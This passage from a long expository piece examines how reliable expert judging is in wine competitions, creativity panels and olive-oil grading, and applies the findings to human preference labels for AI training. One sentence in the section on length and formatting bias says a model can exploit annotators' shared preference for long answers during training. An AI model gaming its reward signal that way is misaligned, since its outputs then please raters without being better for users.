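| Wine, from the study that measured both | 44% |
| Abstract artworks | 75% |

Small differences in this table mean little. *Warm, lively, rough?*, which compared art history students with lay people, gives no standard errors for the index because the usual methods describe the precision of such estimates badly. It treats its comparisons as purely descriptive. But the gap between abstract art and the rest is large enough to take seriously, and other research supports it.

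Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, found that people agree more about faces and natural landscapes than about paintings and architecture. People were about equally consistent with themselves in all four domains, so the lower agreement about paintings came from personal taste rather than noisier ratings. One possible explanation is that faces and landscapes mattered to survival and reproduction for long enough to give people similar preferences, while preferences for art depend more on what each person has seen and learned.

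Asking people to set their own taste aside helps less where no common standard exists. Leder and colleagues asked some women to rate faces and abstract art by guessing other people's preferences. They expected this instruction to make shared taste play a larger part in the ratings, but it had a weaker effect for abstract art than for faces. People may know that others tend to like smooth skin and youth but have no similar rule for abstract paintings. An organiser who tells judges to score quality rather than their own liking is relying on them to know such a rule.

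### Why panels seem to agree about creative work

These results seem to conflict with many studies in which experts agree well about creativity. The psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced the Consensual Assessment Technique in 1982, and it has become a standard way to measure how creative a poem, a collage or a story is. Researchers give participants the same task, then ask people with experience in the field to rate the results. The judges work alone, without a definition of creativity. They see the works in different random orders and compare them with one another rather than with an outside standard. Like Hume, Amabile relies on the joint verdict of suitable people, and a work counts as creative to the extent that they independently agree it is.

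Researchers usually report this agreement as Cronbach's alpha, which Honekopp discusses. They often treat 0.70 as acceptable, and many panels exceed 0.80. But alpha measures the reliability of the panel's average score. When the judges' scores have equal variance, alpha has the same formula as the correlation between two panels' averages, so it rises with the number of judges even if individual judges agree no more closely.

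| Judges on the panel | Alpha if pairs correlate at 0.34 | Pair correlation needed for an alpha of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.17 |

Ten wine judges with Ashton's average consensus would reach an alpha of 0.84 and look like an exemplary panel. Twenty judges could reach 0.80 even if two typical judges, choosing between two works, agreed only 55% of the time.

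*Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* reports a gap between single judges and averages in ratings of the beauty of images, similar to the one for abstract art. Individual raters correlated at 0.40 on average, and a few correlated negatively with the rest, but the average ratings of two random halves of the group correlated at 0.976.

On some creativity panels, individual pairs of judges agree well. An alpha of 0.80 from three judges requires an average correlation of 0.57 between pairs, which is higher than for most wine judges. Creativity panels often rate work by students or children, which probably varies more in quality than the wines in a competition, and larger differences in quality are easier to agree on.

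A high alpha means that another panel of similar people would probably produce a similar average, but it is much weaker evidence that individual verdicts are reliable. If a developer collects only one judge's choice for each preference pair, the relevant figure is the correlation between individual judges.

### Disagreement as error or as a difference in taste

Competitions usually treat disagreement among judges as a defect. Hildegarde Heymann, a sensory scientist at the University of California, Davis, told the Los Angeles Times that wine judges have too little training in sensory perception to give repeatable verdicts. In *Ranking wines using the Shapley value*, Ginsburgh and Zang (2013) suspect the rating method instead and propose that judges simply choose the wines that deserve a medal. Both explanations imply that there is a better result, which the competition failed to reach.

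Wendy Parr, who studies how experts perceive wine, instead regards differences between tasters as "valid data in themselves", because they reflect each person's physiology, experience and knowledge (quoted in Livat, Remaud and Fernández-Olmos, 2024, *Factors explaining differences in wine experts' ratings*). A variety of experts can also be useful, because a drinker learns more from a critic with similar tastes than from a panel's average, though finding such a critic takes time and effort.

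Experts with different training judge by different standards. Livat and colleagues describe research in which experts agreed about the overall quality of wines but perceived their sensory traits differently. Experts trained as sommeliers leaned towards traditional European styles, while those with Wine and Spirit Education Trust qualifications leaned towards the styles of newer wine regions. In those regions, some experts accept as part of a wine's style what others consider a slight fault. National background seems to matter less, at least for familiar wines. French and Spanish winemaking specialists judged quality similarly, as did French and New Zealand experts who tasted Pinot noir.

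Livat and colleagues' own data came from the 2022 International Wine and Spirits Competition, where 91 judges gave 18,224 scores to 5,395 wines. Judges who buy wine for restaurants and bars gave lower scores than those who buy for shops, and women gave lower scores than men. Judges gave higher scores when a Master of Wine, the holder of a prestigious trade qualification, sat on their team. These are mostly differences in generosity, which affect medals more than comparisons between wines.

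Judges sometimes disagree because they use different criteria. Bodington (2025) reports that in discussions after a tasting, one judge says she rewarded wines that were typical of their kind, another says she rewarded quality, and a third says she rewarded whatever she liked. Several judges considered the price they imagined for a wine. Others gave high scores because medals have commercial value and help keep the competition going. If each judge used the same criteria at every tasting, the calculation above would count these differences as personal taste, although clearer instructions might remove many of them.

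Which of the two readings is right therefore depends on the part of the disagreement. Parr's defence can apply to differences between judges that recur, but not to occasion noise, because a judge who reverses her verdict on an identical glass has not expressed two valid tastes. In the first table, the recurring differences make up at most 24% of the variance that judges do not share, or 54% if the single study is the better guide.

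### Why judges agree more about bad work

Judges seem to agree more easily that something is bad than that it is excellent. Hodgson's State Fair judges repeated their scores mostly when they rejected a wine. Bodington proposes a "vinegar axiom", that even judges with little skill can recognise a very flawed wine and will agree with skilled judges about it.

Part of the explanation is that a single serious fault can ruin a work. A wine that smells of vinegar fails even if its colour is fine. Excellence usually requires several qualities at once, and judges who recognise all of them can still weigh them differently. Readers may disagree, for example, about whether good prose makes up for a slow plot.

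Judges also agree more often about wines that are further apart in quality. If a judge's repeat scores have Hodgson's median standard deviation of 3.6 points, she will correctly order two wines that are 2 points apart in her settled opinion about 65% of the time. If one wine is faulty and 15 points worse, she will do so more than 99% of the time. Two such judges with identical tastes would agree on the order of the close pair only 55% of the time, but would almost always agree that the faulty wine is worse. They would agree about a masterpiece among mediocre wines for the same reason. But in a competition full of competent entries, a faulty wine is likely to be further from the rest in quality than an excellent one.

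Judges do not always agree more about what is bad than about what is good. The vinegar axiom is an assumption illustrated with an extreme case, and the State Fair's judges often gave respectable medals to wines they had also rejected. Experts disagree about mild faults too, as Parker and Robinson did about the 2003 Pavie. Studies of faces have found as much agreement about attractive faces as about unattractive ones.

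Where the pattern holds, judges can give better feedback about what to avoid than about what to aim for. Their reasons are probably also more useful when they are pointing out faults. Livat and colleagues cite research showing that winemakers describe wines in technical terms, by the presence or absence of faults, while critics rely on metaphor. A writer can act more easily on "the character's name changes halfway through" than on "the story lacks life." During training, pairs with one plainly broken output should give dependable labels. As the model improves, more pairs will contain two competent outputs, and judges' choices will depend more on personal taste and noise.

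## How the setting changes a verdict

When two works are close in quality, the setting can also decide which one a judge prefers. If all the judges share that setting, averaging their verdicts reduces occasion noise but not this context bias.

Suppose that a wine's place in the tasting order adds 2 points to every judge's score, and that each judge has occasion noise with a standard deviation of 3.6 points, Hodgson's median. The typical error of the average score from k judges is then √(2² + 3.6²/k), which is 4.1 points for one judge, 2.7 for four and 2.0 for a hundred. The shared bias also makes the judges agree more, so the panel looks more accurate than it is.

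### Order of tasting and performance

Some of the clearest evidence comes from an experiment with identical wines. In *Order in Choice*, Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues told 142 students and local residents in Ontario that they would taste between two and five local wines, but all of a person's glasses held the same wine. Each person named a favourite at the end. About 70% of those who had two glasses chose the first, and in every longer sequence people chose the first glass more often than the second or third.

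A larger panel would make a bias toward the first glass more likely to decide the result. Suppose both glasses hold the same wine and each judge independently has a 70% chance of choosing the first. A majority of five judges will choose it 84% of the time, and a majority of eleven will do so 92% of the time, so the organiser would see a convincing winner even though the wines are identical.

In sequences of four or five, people who knew more about wine also favoured the last glass. Mantonakis and colleagues explain both effects by supposing that tasters compare each new glass with their current favourite, which wins about 70% of the time. The first of five wines has to win four comparisons, while the last has to win only one. In order of tasting, the five wines then have a 24%, 10%, 15%, 21% and 30% chance of being the final choice. The model fits the data better if later favourites are harder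 to beat. Less knowledgeable tasters may make fewer of these comparisons as the sequence grows, which would explain why they didn't favour the last glass.

Outside the laboratory, the favoured position varies. *Serial Position Bias Among Experts* (Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego, 2025) found that the expert judges in the blind technical challenge on *The Great British Bake Off* favoured the first dish they tasted. But *In the real world, people prefer their last whisky* (Quigley-McBride, Franco and colleagues) found that people at 136 real tastings of seven whiskies each rated the last one highest. *Order effects in choice are selectively modulated by cognitive load* found that when people chose their favourites from a sequence of artworks, a distracting task between the works weakened the advantage of going first. An organiser therefore can't correct scores by subtracting a position effect measured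 in another contest.

*Save the last dance for me* (Bruine de Bruin, 2005) found that later performers tended to score higher in the Eurovision Song Contest and in the World and European figure skating championships. The pattern was similar in years when Eurovision juries scored each song immediately and in years when they waited until the end, so fading memories of the early songs can't be the whole explanation. Dean, in *Important Eurovision research*, quotes a newspaper's summary of the same work, in which the first act had a 6% chance of winning and the last a 13% chance.

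Actuaries Digital's *How Australia Could Have Won Eurovision* (2024) compares audience votes with jury votes for the contests from 2016 to 2023. Relative to the juries, audiences gave an act 2.6 more points for each later slot. That adds up to 66 points between the first act and the last, compared with an average winning margin of 76. If juries also favour late acts, the comparison understates the effect of a later slot on audience votes. It could also overstate the effect, because Eurovision's producers arranged the running order in those years and may have put crowd-pleasing acts near the end.

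The Queen Elisabeth competition in Brussels randomly assigns the order in which musicians perform. In *Expert opinion and compensation*, Ginsburgh and Van Ours used data from eleven consecutive piano competitions there. The order had nothing to do with the pianists' ability, yet those who performed later tended to place higher.

A random draw gives every pianist the same chance of a good slot, but, as Bruine de Bruin points out, it does not reduce the order effect. The whole jury then hears the pianists in the same order, so those who drew bad slots stay at a disadvantage. Wine organisers and AI developers can avoid this by giving each judge a different order.

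### Colour, labels and reputation

*The Color of Odors* (Morrot, Brochet and Dubourdieu, 2001) tested whether a wine's colour affects how people describe its smell. Fifty-four oenology undergraduates at Bordeaux received a white wine and a red, listed words for their smells, and said which wine had more of each. A week later, they used their own lists to compare the same white wine with a sample of it dyed red. They mostly gave the dyed sample the words they had used for the red, such as cherry and blackcurrant, and dropped the words they had used for the white.

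Morrot and colleagues tested whether the dye had a smell by asking 50 other people to pick the odd glass out of three without seeing the colour. They succeeded in 120 of 300 attempts, which the researchers took as no better than guessing. But guessing would produce about 100 successes on average, and 120 or more only about 1% of the time if the attempts were independent. The dye may therefore have been faintly detectable, though that would hardly explain why a white wine seemed to smell of cherries.

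The method probably exaggerated the size of the effect. For every word, the students had to choose one of two glasses that smelled almost the same, so even a slight influence of colour could determine their choice. *How to transform the odor of a white wine* (Twistel, Von Castell and Oberfeld-Twistel, 2022) repeated the experiment with intensity ratings. People still perceived red-wine smells more strongly in the dyed white than in the undyed one. In black glasses, which hid the colour, they detected some of these smells in the white wine too, but less intensely than in the red. The colour may therefore direct attention to smells already in the wine.

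People can usually tell red from white by smell alone. Morrot's team estimated a success rate of about 70%, and Smith cites a later study in which both experts and novices could tell them apart. The dye experiment recorded descriptions, not scores, so it doesn't show that colour changes how good people think a wine is.

Labels affect enjoyment more directly. In the blind tastings in Ashton's *Nothing Good Ever Came from New Jersey* (2014), neither wine club members nor experienced professionals distinguished New Jersey reds from Californian ones in their enjoyment ratings. Ashton then told tasters that some of the wines came from New Jersey, but not which ones. The tasters gave lower ratings to the wines they believed were from there. They formed these beliefs themselves, although Bodington describes the study as an experiment with false labels. Some may have disliked a wine first and then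 concluded that it came from New Jersey.

*The impact of wine tasters’ expectations on wine quality ratings and willingness-to-pay* (Masset and Raub, 2023) reports an experiment in which students at a hospitality school tasted the same red wine from a plain decanter, then from a €40 bottle of Ghemme, and finally from a €150 bottle of Barolo. They rated it much higher from the bottles than from the decanter, but only slightly higher from the Barolo bottle than from the Ghemme bottle. Everyone tasted in this order, so the order may account for part of the rise.

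In another experiment, the students scored three wines blind and then learned that a leading wine magazine had given the wines 93, 97 and 93 points. The researchers then served two of the wines again without saying so. The average scores rose by 13.1 and 10.6 points, and no student noticed the repetition. Much of this rise could come from a change in how the students used the scale. A student who learns that a magazine scored the wines in the nineties may give the next glass 85 instead of 72 without enjoying it any more.

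The remaining experiment did test which wine the students preferred. Two groups tasted the same two wines in opposite orders, and both heard that the first had 90 points and the second 96. Both groups preferred the second wine, although for one group it was actually the lower-rated one. The preference was weaker in that group, so the wine itself still mattered. When the researchers announced prices instead, the misinformed group did not rate the supposedly more expensive wine higher, though the two prices were fairly close, at 50 and 70 Swiss francs.

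Expertise does not reliably protect people from these effects. The *Bake Off* judges are experts, and knowledgeable tasters in Ontario were in some ways more sensitive to order than novices. Smith argues that colour misleads experts more easily because they rely on it more when they taste. In two of Masset and Raub's three experiments, students who considered themselves good tasters tended to adjust their ratings more, though the samples were small and the evidence was mixed.

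### Biases that survive blind tasting

Even when wine judges can't see the label, the form, the room and the competition's incentives may influence their scores, according to Bodington's 2023 review. The California State Fair's forms print each wine's grape, vintage, alcohol and residual sugar beside the space for the rating, and nobody has tested how much this affects the scores. In one experiment with more than 3,000 novice tasters, the colour of the lighting and the type of music changed the ratings. Some judges have told Bodington that officials asked them to award more Golds to please the producers who pay to enter. He knew of no documented analysis of how such pressure affects results.

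The scoring scale can also distort scores. Under the rules of the International Organisation of Vine and Wine, a wine needs 80 points for a Bronze, 85 for a Silver and 90 for a Gold. In about 8,400 ratings under these rules, unusually many scores fell just below the thresholds. Judges may choose the medal first and the number second, so that a judge who has decided against a Gold writes 89 instead of 87. If so, the difference between 89 and 90 means much more to her than the difference between 88 and 89, but an average treats them as equal. Bodington suggests that such scores may be better read as rankings.

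The other wines in a tasting may also affect a wine's score. Judges have reported being tempted to overrate a dry, acidic wine after several sweet or alcoholic ones, because it is refreshing. A judge may also score the first wine and then score the rest relative to it. These reports are anecdotal, but they suggest that shuffling the order would not fully remove the effect. If most wines in a competition are sweet, a dry one will usually follow a sweet one even when the order is random.

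### People who label AI outputs

People who label AI outputs also work in a setting they did not choose. They answer a fixed question on a fixed scale, often about a request that means nothing to them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should ask whether such answers express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

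A judge's response may be one of four kinds. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference but has to answer. A constructed preference is formed on the spot from whatever considerations stand out. A measurement artefact comes from a failure of the task, as when someone misreads it. A genuine preference reflects a real attitude, though not necessarily a fully settled one.

The researchers applied this scheme to PRISM, a dataset in which people rate AI responses. They found 44 cases in which the same person scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

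| Kind of response | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
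| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

These proportions describe only contradictory ratings. The sorting also depends partly on what the exchange was about, because the scheme treats a contradiction as a non-attitude when the content gives no plausible basis for a preference. The finding that all the contradictions about greetings and similar content were non-attitudes is therefore not very informative.

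Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks on consistency. The first repeats an item later, the second rewords it without changing its meaning, and the third changes the order of presentation. The fourth compares a person's answers to different items about the same value. For the rewording check, they used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. In 16.7% of comparisons between equivalent prompts, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and a reworded version 0.

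The more consistent half of the annotators rated the prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did, and removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. These data concern harm rather than taste, and some of the reversals may not reflect inconsistency, since removing the same number of people at random would also reverse some close votes. The link between consistency and severity could be partly an artifact of the rating scale, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

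The four kinds of response still make sense for taste. An annotator who never reads poetry may have no preference between two sonnets. Another annotator may prefer the more original story when the instructions mention creativity and the more polished one when they mention quality. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete outputs is sometimes easier than answering an abstract question, and that people probably have stable preferences when one output is clearly better. Constructed preferences should matter most when both outputs are competent.

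Like other tests of reliability, these checks do not establish validity. Two annotators who take "creative" to mean different things can both pass all four, and so can someone who always prefers the longer answer.

### What random order and hidden labels remove

When two outputs appear one after the other or side by side, a developer can randomise their positions for each annotator. Suppose 70% of people would prefer story A to story B if position had no effect, and the first position adds as much to a story's score as it did for the identical wines in Ontario. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A then wins 84% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. With random positions, A still wins 67% of the time overall, slightly less than the unbiased 70%, but individual labels remain biased. A developer who records the positions can also estimate the first-position advantage and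 include it in the formula as a separate term.

Telling readers that an AI wrote a text can act as a label, like the Barolo bottle. It might lower a reader's rating through prejudice, or raise it because she expected less. A developer can measure the effect in a particular group of readers by splitting the group in half at random, giving everyone the same story, and telling one half that a person wrote it and the other that a model did. If annotators know that a model wrote both outputs in a preference pair, a bias that affects the two equally will cancel out, just as a judge's generosity does. The bias remains when people compare a model's story with a human author's and know which is which.

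Length and formatting are harder to deal with than position because they are part of the output. Randomizing the order of outputs doesn't remove a shared preference for long answers or neat headings, which a model can exploit during training. A developer can show annotators outputs of similar length and in the same format, but then learns less about when a longer answer is better.

| Source of bias | Remedy | What can remain |
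|---|---|---|
| Order or position | A different random order for each judge | Extra noise in each verdict |
| Price, reputation or authorship | Hiding the information | Judges' guesses about it |
| Medal thresholds | Direct comparisons between items | Bias from the order of comparison |
| Lighting, interface or wording | Different versions for different judges | Anything all the versions share |
| Length or formatting | Matched outputs | Preferences for other surface features |

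### When the setting belongs to the work

These remedies assume that the setting is separate from what the judge is assessing, which is not always true. A wine that seems harsh on its own may be excellent with oysters, and a quiet poem may depend on the one before it in the book. Smith argues that knowledge can also improve tasting. A taster who knows the vineyard and vintage can consider whether the wine is good for a poor year, which she cannot do with an anonymous glass.

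Information can also change the experience itself. Masset and Raub cite research in which the stated price of a wine affected both people's ratings and the pleasure inferred from their brain activity. A person who enjoys a wine more because she thinks it is expensive may be reporting her enjoyment accurately. But her verdict then applies to the wine together with its price, and may mislead someone who drinks it without seeing the price.

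The right setting for a test depends on how people will use the verdict. A restaurant choosing a wine to serve with oysters should have its judges taste the candidates with oysters. A developer who wants a model to write poems for a collection should show annotators the surrounding poems. Judges may be told a wine's true vintage if drinkers will know it too, but they should not be given a false label. An advantage that a story gained only by appearing on the left of the screen is much harder to defend, because no later reader will see it in that position.

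## Selecting, training and monitoring a panel

Random order and hidden labels improve judging conditions, but they don't help a judge who cannot perceive the differences she is scoring. Sensory scientists, who use people's senses to measure foods, drinks and cosmetics, treat a panel as a measuring instrument. They select people who can detect the relevant traits, train them on samples of known intensity, and keep checking their performance. *Sensory Panel Performance Evaluation* (2021), a review of these methods, cites guidance that an organiser who needs ten tasters at every session should recruit about 40 candidates and keep 20.

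Many organisers do much less. The review cites a survey that found only 20% of published papers used any tool to measure their panel's performance, and Bodington notes that only a few wine competitions test their judges.

### Four measures of a judge

The International Organization for Standardization's *Sensory analysis* (ISO 11132, 2021) covers panels that score the intensity of named attributes, such as sweetness. Discrimination is a judge's ability to give different products clearly different scores. Repeatability is how close her repeated scores for the same product are, usually measured in points rather than as a correlation. Agreement is how well her average scores for the products correspond to the panel's. Scale use describes her scoring habits, such as scoring everything high or spreading her scores unusually widely.

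An analyst can calculate all four from the same replicated scores. Anna and Ben, the judges who were reliable but had no consensus, each scored four wines twice. Anna's averages for wines A to D are 6, 7.5, 7.5 and 9, and Ben's are 7.5, 9, 6 and 7.5. Each judge's repeatability, the standard deviation of their repeated scores around these averages, is 0.5.

Analysis of variance measures discrimination with a ratio called F. It is the variance of a judge's product averages, times the number of repeats, divided by the variance of her repeated scores for the same product. For both Anna and Ben, that is 1.5 × 2 / 0.25 = 12. Random scoring would produce a ratio above 6.6 only 5% of the time, so both discriminate between the wines. Both also give an average score of 7.5, so neither is more generous. Their averages for each wine have a correlation of 0, so they fail only on agreement.

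ISO compares each judge with the panel's average, which can overstate agreement because the average includes her own scores. If Anna and Ben were the whole panel and their scores were uncorrelated, each would still correlate at 0.71 with the average. *Sensory Panel Performance Evaluation* therefore recommends comparing each judge with the average of the others. ISO also warns that with fewer than six products, a correlation can reach 0.7 by chance.

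Serving order also involves a trade-off. In a Williams Latin square, each judge tastes the products in a different order, and each product is followed by a different one for each judge. This limits the effect of aftertaste on the panel's averages, but judges may disagree partly because they tasted in different orders. An organiser who mainly wants to compare the judges can serve everyone in the same order.

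### Telling a wide range from a real disagreement

Suppose that a large panel scores the sweetness of four wines, and that two of its members, Clara and David, give these scores.

| Wine | Panel average | Clara | David |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| F | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| G | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| H | 7 | 9 | 6 |

Clara ranks the wines exactly as the panel does but spaces them twice as far apart. David reverses the order of E and F, and of G and H. Ordinary analysis of variance puts both kinds of disagreement into one term, the interaction between judge and product. The squared differences from the panel's averages add up to 10 for Clara and 4 for David, so Clara looks like the bigger problem.

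The mixed assessor model separates the two. It writes judge i's score for product j on occasion k as:

score = μ + αᵢ + νⱼ + βᵢxⱼ + dᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₖ

Here μ is the overall average, α is the judge's generosity, ν is the product's effect and ε is the random error of one tasting. The term x is how far the panel's average for that product is from the overall average, and β is how much the judge stretches or compresses those distances. A judge who uses the same range as the panel has a β of 0. The term d is the judge's remaining disagreement about the products. Clara has a β of 1 and no disagreement. David has a β of −0.2, and disagreement accounts for 3.6 of his 4 points.

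*Taking individual scaling differences into account by analyzing profile data* (Brockhoff, Schlich and Skovgaard) applied the model to 8,619 attributes from 369 datasets. Judges differed significantly in their range on 45.3% of the attributes. The model found significant differences between products on 66.1%, compared with 60.3% for the traditional analysis, because it doesn't count differences in range as error.

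When correcting for differences in how assessors use the scale leads to more detected differences between products, the extra differences may not be real. In *Critical evaluation of assessor difference correction approaches in sensory analysis*, Smilde and Næs make this point about an earlier comparison of such corrections. A correction can raise the test statistic even when the products are identical, so analysts first need to know how it behaves in that case.

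A taster may use a narrow range of scores out of habit or because she perceives smaller differences. *Multiplicative decomposition of the scaling effect in the Mixed Assessor Model* divides how widely a person spreads their scores into a general tendency and a part specific to each attribute. In 187 datasets, smokers and people over sixty spread their scores less than others. The attribute-specific part varied more between people for aroma and flavour than for texture and appearance, which may reflect real differences in sensitivity. If a taster barely perceives an aroma, stretching her scores to match the panel's range will also magnify the noise in them.

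Panel leaders can use *The MAM-CAP table*, a diagnostic tool built on the model, to see which judges are responsible for problems of range, repeatability or disagreement. Clara may only need a reminder of what the ends of the scale mean, whereas David may need to taste some reference samples. Clara would choose the same winner as the panel in all six possible preference pairs, so she needs no correction for those, but David would choose differently in two.

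### The olive oil panel

A panel's verdict can determine the grade under which a producer may legally sell virgin olive oil. Under the International Olive Council's *Method for the Organoleptic Assessment of Virgin Olive Oil* (2024), 8 to 12 tasters work in silence and mark the intensity of each defect and each positive attribute on a ten-centimetre line. They must set aside their personal tastes and report only what they perceive. They should taste at most four oils in a session and twelve in a day, far fewer than the number of wines a judge may taste at a large competition.

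In the International Olive Council's *Guide for the Selection, Training and Quality Control* (2024), selection starts with a smelling test. The panel leader dilutes an oil with a strong defect, such as rancidity, to make a row of 12 glasses, each typically 1.5 times as concentrated as the next. A candidate smells the glasses to learn their order, then leaves the room while the leader moves one glass to the end of the row. When she returns, she has to put it back in its place. She does this four times for each of four attributes.

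A candidate is disqualified if any error is more than three places. Otherwise, the leader adds up the squares of her 16 errors, and she fails if the total is above 34. Someone who guessed at random within three places of the right answer would average a total of about 57. The Council set the limit so that someone guessing this way has less than a 5% chance of passing.

A new panel then trains for about 40 hours. The tasters analyse oils individually, discuss the attributes and intensities until their scores are uniform, and compare their scores with the assigned values of reference oils. This gives them feedback that wine judges lack. But the assigned values come from other panels, so a "correct" score is largely one that agrees with other trained tasters.

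The panel's median scores determine the grade, with the defect that the panel perceives most strongly counting as the main defect.

| Grade | Median of the main defect | Median fruitiness |
|---|---|---|
| Extra virgin | 0.0 | Above 0.0 |
| Virgin | Above 0.0, up to 3.5 | Above 0.0 |
| Ordinary virgin | Above 3.5, up to 6.0 | Any |
| Ordinary virgin | Up to 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Lampante | Above 6.0 | Any |

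The leader also checks how closely the tasters agree, using the robust coefficient of variation, CVr:

s* = 1.25 × IQR / (1.35 × √N)

CVr = 100 × s* / median

N is the number of tasters, and IQR is the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of their scores. In one of the Council's examples, eight scores have a median of 1.75 and an IQR of 0.7, so s* is 0.23 and CVr is 13.1%. If CVr is above 20%, the panel has to taste the oil again in another session. Because the formula divides by the median, tasters must agree more closely about faint defects. With eight tasters, the IQR can be up to about 3 points when the median is 5, but only about 0.6 when it is 1.

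### Checking the tasters

The International Olive Council's *Internal quality control guidelines for sensory analysis laboratories* (2026) recommend that at least 9% of the samples be checks, such as hidden duplicates. After six to ten duplicates, the leader calculates two numbers for each taster:

precision number = Σ(first score − second score)² / n

deviation number = Σ(taster's score − panel's median)² / n

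Here n is the number of duplicated oils, and the deviation number uses only one of the two tastings. A taster who exceeds 2.0 on either number needs more training. A precision number of 2.0 corresponds to occasion noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 point on the ten-point scale.

Chance still affects who passes. If errors follow a bell curve and there are six duplicates, a taster with a true standard deviation of 0.7 will fail the precision limit about 6% of the time, and one who is twice as noisy will pass about 20% of the time.

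The Council rightly requires leaders to consider the two numbers together. In its worked example, the panel's medians for six oils are 3.4, 4.1, 2.7, 6.3, 3.4 and 1.7. A taster who marked every oil 3.6 would have a perfect precision number of 0 and a deviation number of 2.01, so she would narrowly fail the deviation test. If the oils were slightly more similar, she would pass both tests without distinguishing between any of them.

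The panel leader also checks tasters against reference oils, ideally once a month. The leader calculates a z-score, which is the taster's score minus the oil's assigned value, divided by a standard deviation (0.7 is the Council's default). A z-score beyond ±2 is a warning, and one beyond ±3 means the taster needs training. For a separate test of competence, the leader can use either a limit of two standard deviations or the oil's narrower confidence limits. The choice can change the result, as in the Council's example, where a taster passes under the two-standard-deviation limit but fails under the confidence limits.

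The panel as a whole has to repeat its medians too. Its normalised error on a duplicated oil must not exceed 1.0:

Eₙ = |median₁ − median₂| / √(U₁² + U₂²)

U is 1.96 times the standard deviation of the median. If the panel leader uses the default standard deviation of 0.7 for both tastings, the medians can differ by 1.9 points and still count as consistent, although the whole virgin grade spans only 3.5 points.

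ISO uses "panel drift" for a gradual change in how a panel scores the same reference product. If all the tasters drift together, they will still agree with one another, so the leader needs to test them on reference oils to detect the drift. The Council's guidelines recommend plotting each taster's z-scores over time. A taster is "out of control" if ten consecutive z-scores fall on the same side of zero, even if each one is within the limits. For an unbiased taster, any given ten scores would all fall on the same side only about 0.2% of the time.

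### Borderline oils

Even a well-trained panel can give an unstable verdict on an oil that is almost extra virgin. Suppose each of eight tasters independently has an even chance of noticing a faint defect. The oil loses its grade if the median defect score is above zero, which requires at least four tasters to notice the defect. That would happen at about 64% of sittings, and the oil would keep its grade at the rest.

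The 20% rule makes this less harsh on the producer. If four or five tasters notice the defect, CVr is always above 20%, so the panel has to repeat the tasting. If only three notice it, the median is zero, CVr for the defect cannot be calculated, and the oil is extra virgin as long as the panel also finds it fruity. Because narrow failures are retasted and narrow passes are not, this oil would end up as extra virgin at least 71% of the time if the leader repeated the tasting until the defect score was valid.

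A producer whose oil fails an official check can ask for assessments by two other panels, and keeps the declared grade only if both confirm it. Each panel tastes the oil in two sessions and averages the two medians, so an extra virgin oil normally needs a clean result in all four sessions. If either panel does not confirm the grade, the producer pays for the assessments.

Because the panel calculates a separate median for each defect, an oil can pass as extra virgin even when most tasters find a fault. If three of eight tasters call it rancid and three others call it musty, both medians are zero. Hume's two kinsmen, one of whom tasted iron and the other leather, would have been outvoted in the same way. Training tasters in a shared vocabulary makes such splits less likely. The panel leader can also ask a taster to reconsider an anomalous score sheet, but if only the tasters who stand out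 have to reconsider, the panel will look more unanimous than it was.

### Accrediting wine judges

Hodgson (2009), in *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?*, proposed a comparable standard for wine experts, a weighted kappa of at least 0.7 on wines they score more than once. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, with larger gaps between scores usually counting more. At both the California State Fair and in Gawel and Godden's study, fewer than 30% of the judges reached 0.7.

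He and Cao then developed an accreditation test in *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* (2013), based on the premise that an expert will give similar awards to identical wines. They define "similar" in several ways, by how many adjacent awards a judge's scores may span, and calculate the probability of passing by chance under each definition.

Such a test is hard to pass. Suppose that, in a simple version, a judge rates four wines three times each on the Fair's ten-step scale, and her three ratings of each wine must fall within three adjacent steps. Someone rating at random would pass on a given wine 16% of the time and on all four less than once in a thousand tries. A judge whose ratings of the same wine have a standard deviation of 1.3 steps, the average Bodington found at the Fair, would pass on a given wine about 64% of the time but on all four only about one time in six.

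Few judges at a major competition passed Hodgson and Cao's test, and many who failed had vast professional experience. When the test was still new, Hodgson told the Observer, in an article carried by the NZ Herald, that he had not yet found anyone who passed. Passing may not predict a judge's consistency for long, since the Fair's most consistent judges one year were not reliably consistent the next.

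A judge who gives every wine a Silver would pass a consistency test. Cao and Stokes (2010) deal with this by dividing a judge's performance into bias, her tendency to score high or low; discrimination, her ability to separate better wines from worse ones; and variation, her inconsistency on the same wine. The Silver judge has no variation, but she has no discrimination either. A competition can correct for bias if it knows how large it is, but it can't recover distinctions that a judge never made.

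Many-facet Rasch models estimate a judge's severity and an item's quality at the same time. With only two possible results, a medal or none, the model is:

P(medal) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(quality − severity)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the judge's severity in place of the rival's score. A wine with a quality of 1 has an 88% chance of a medal from a lenient judge with a severity of −1, but only 50% from a strict judge with a severity of 1. For longer scales, the model adds a threshold for each step. The estimates require some overlap in the wines that judges taste. If one panel tastes only the first flight and another only the second, high scores in the first flight could be due to better wines or more lenient judges.

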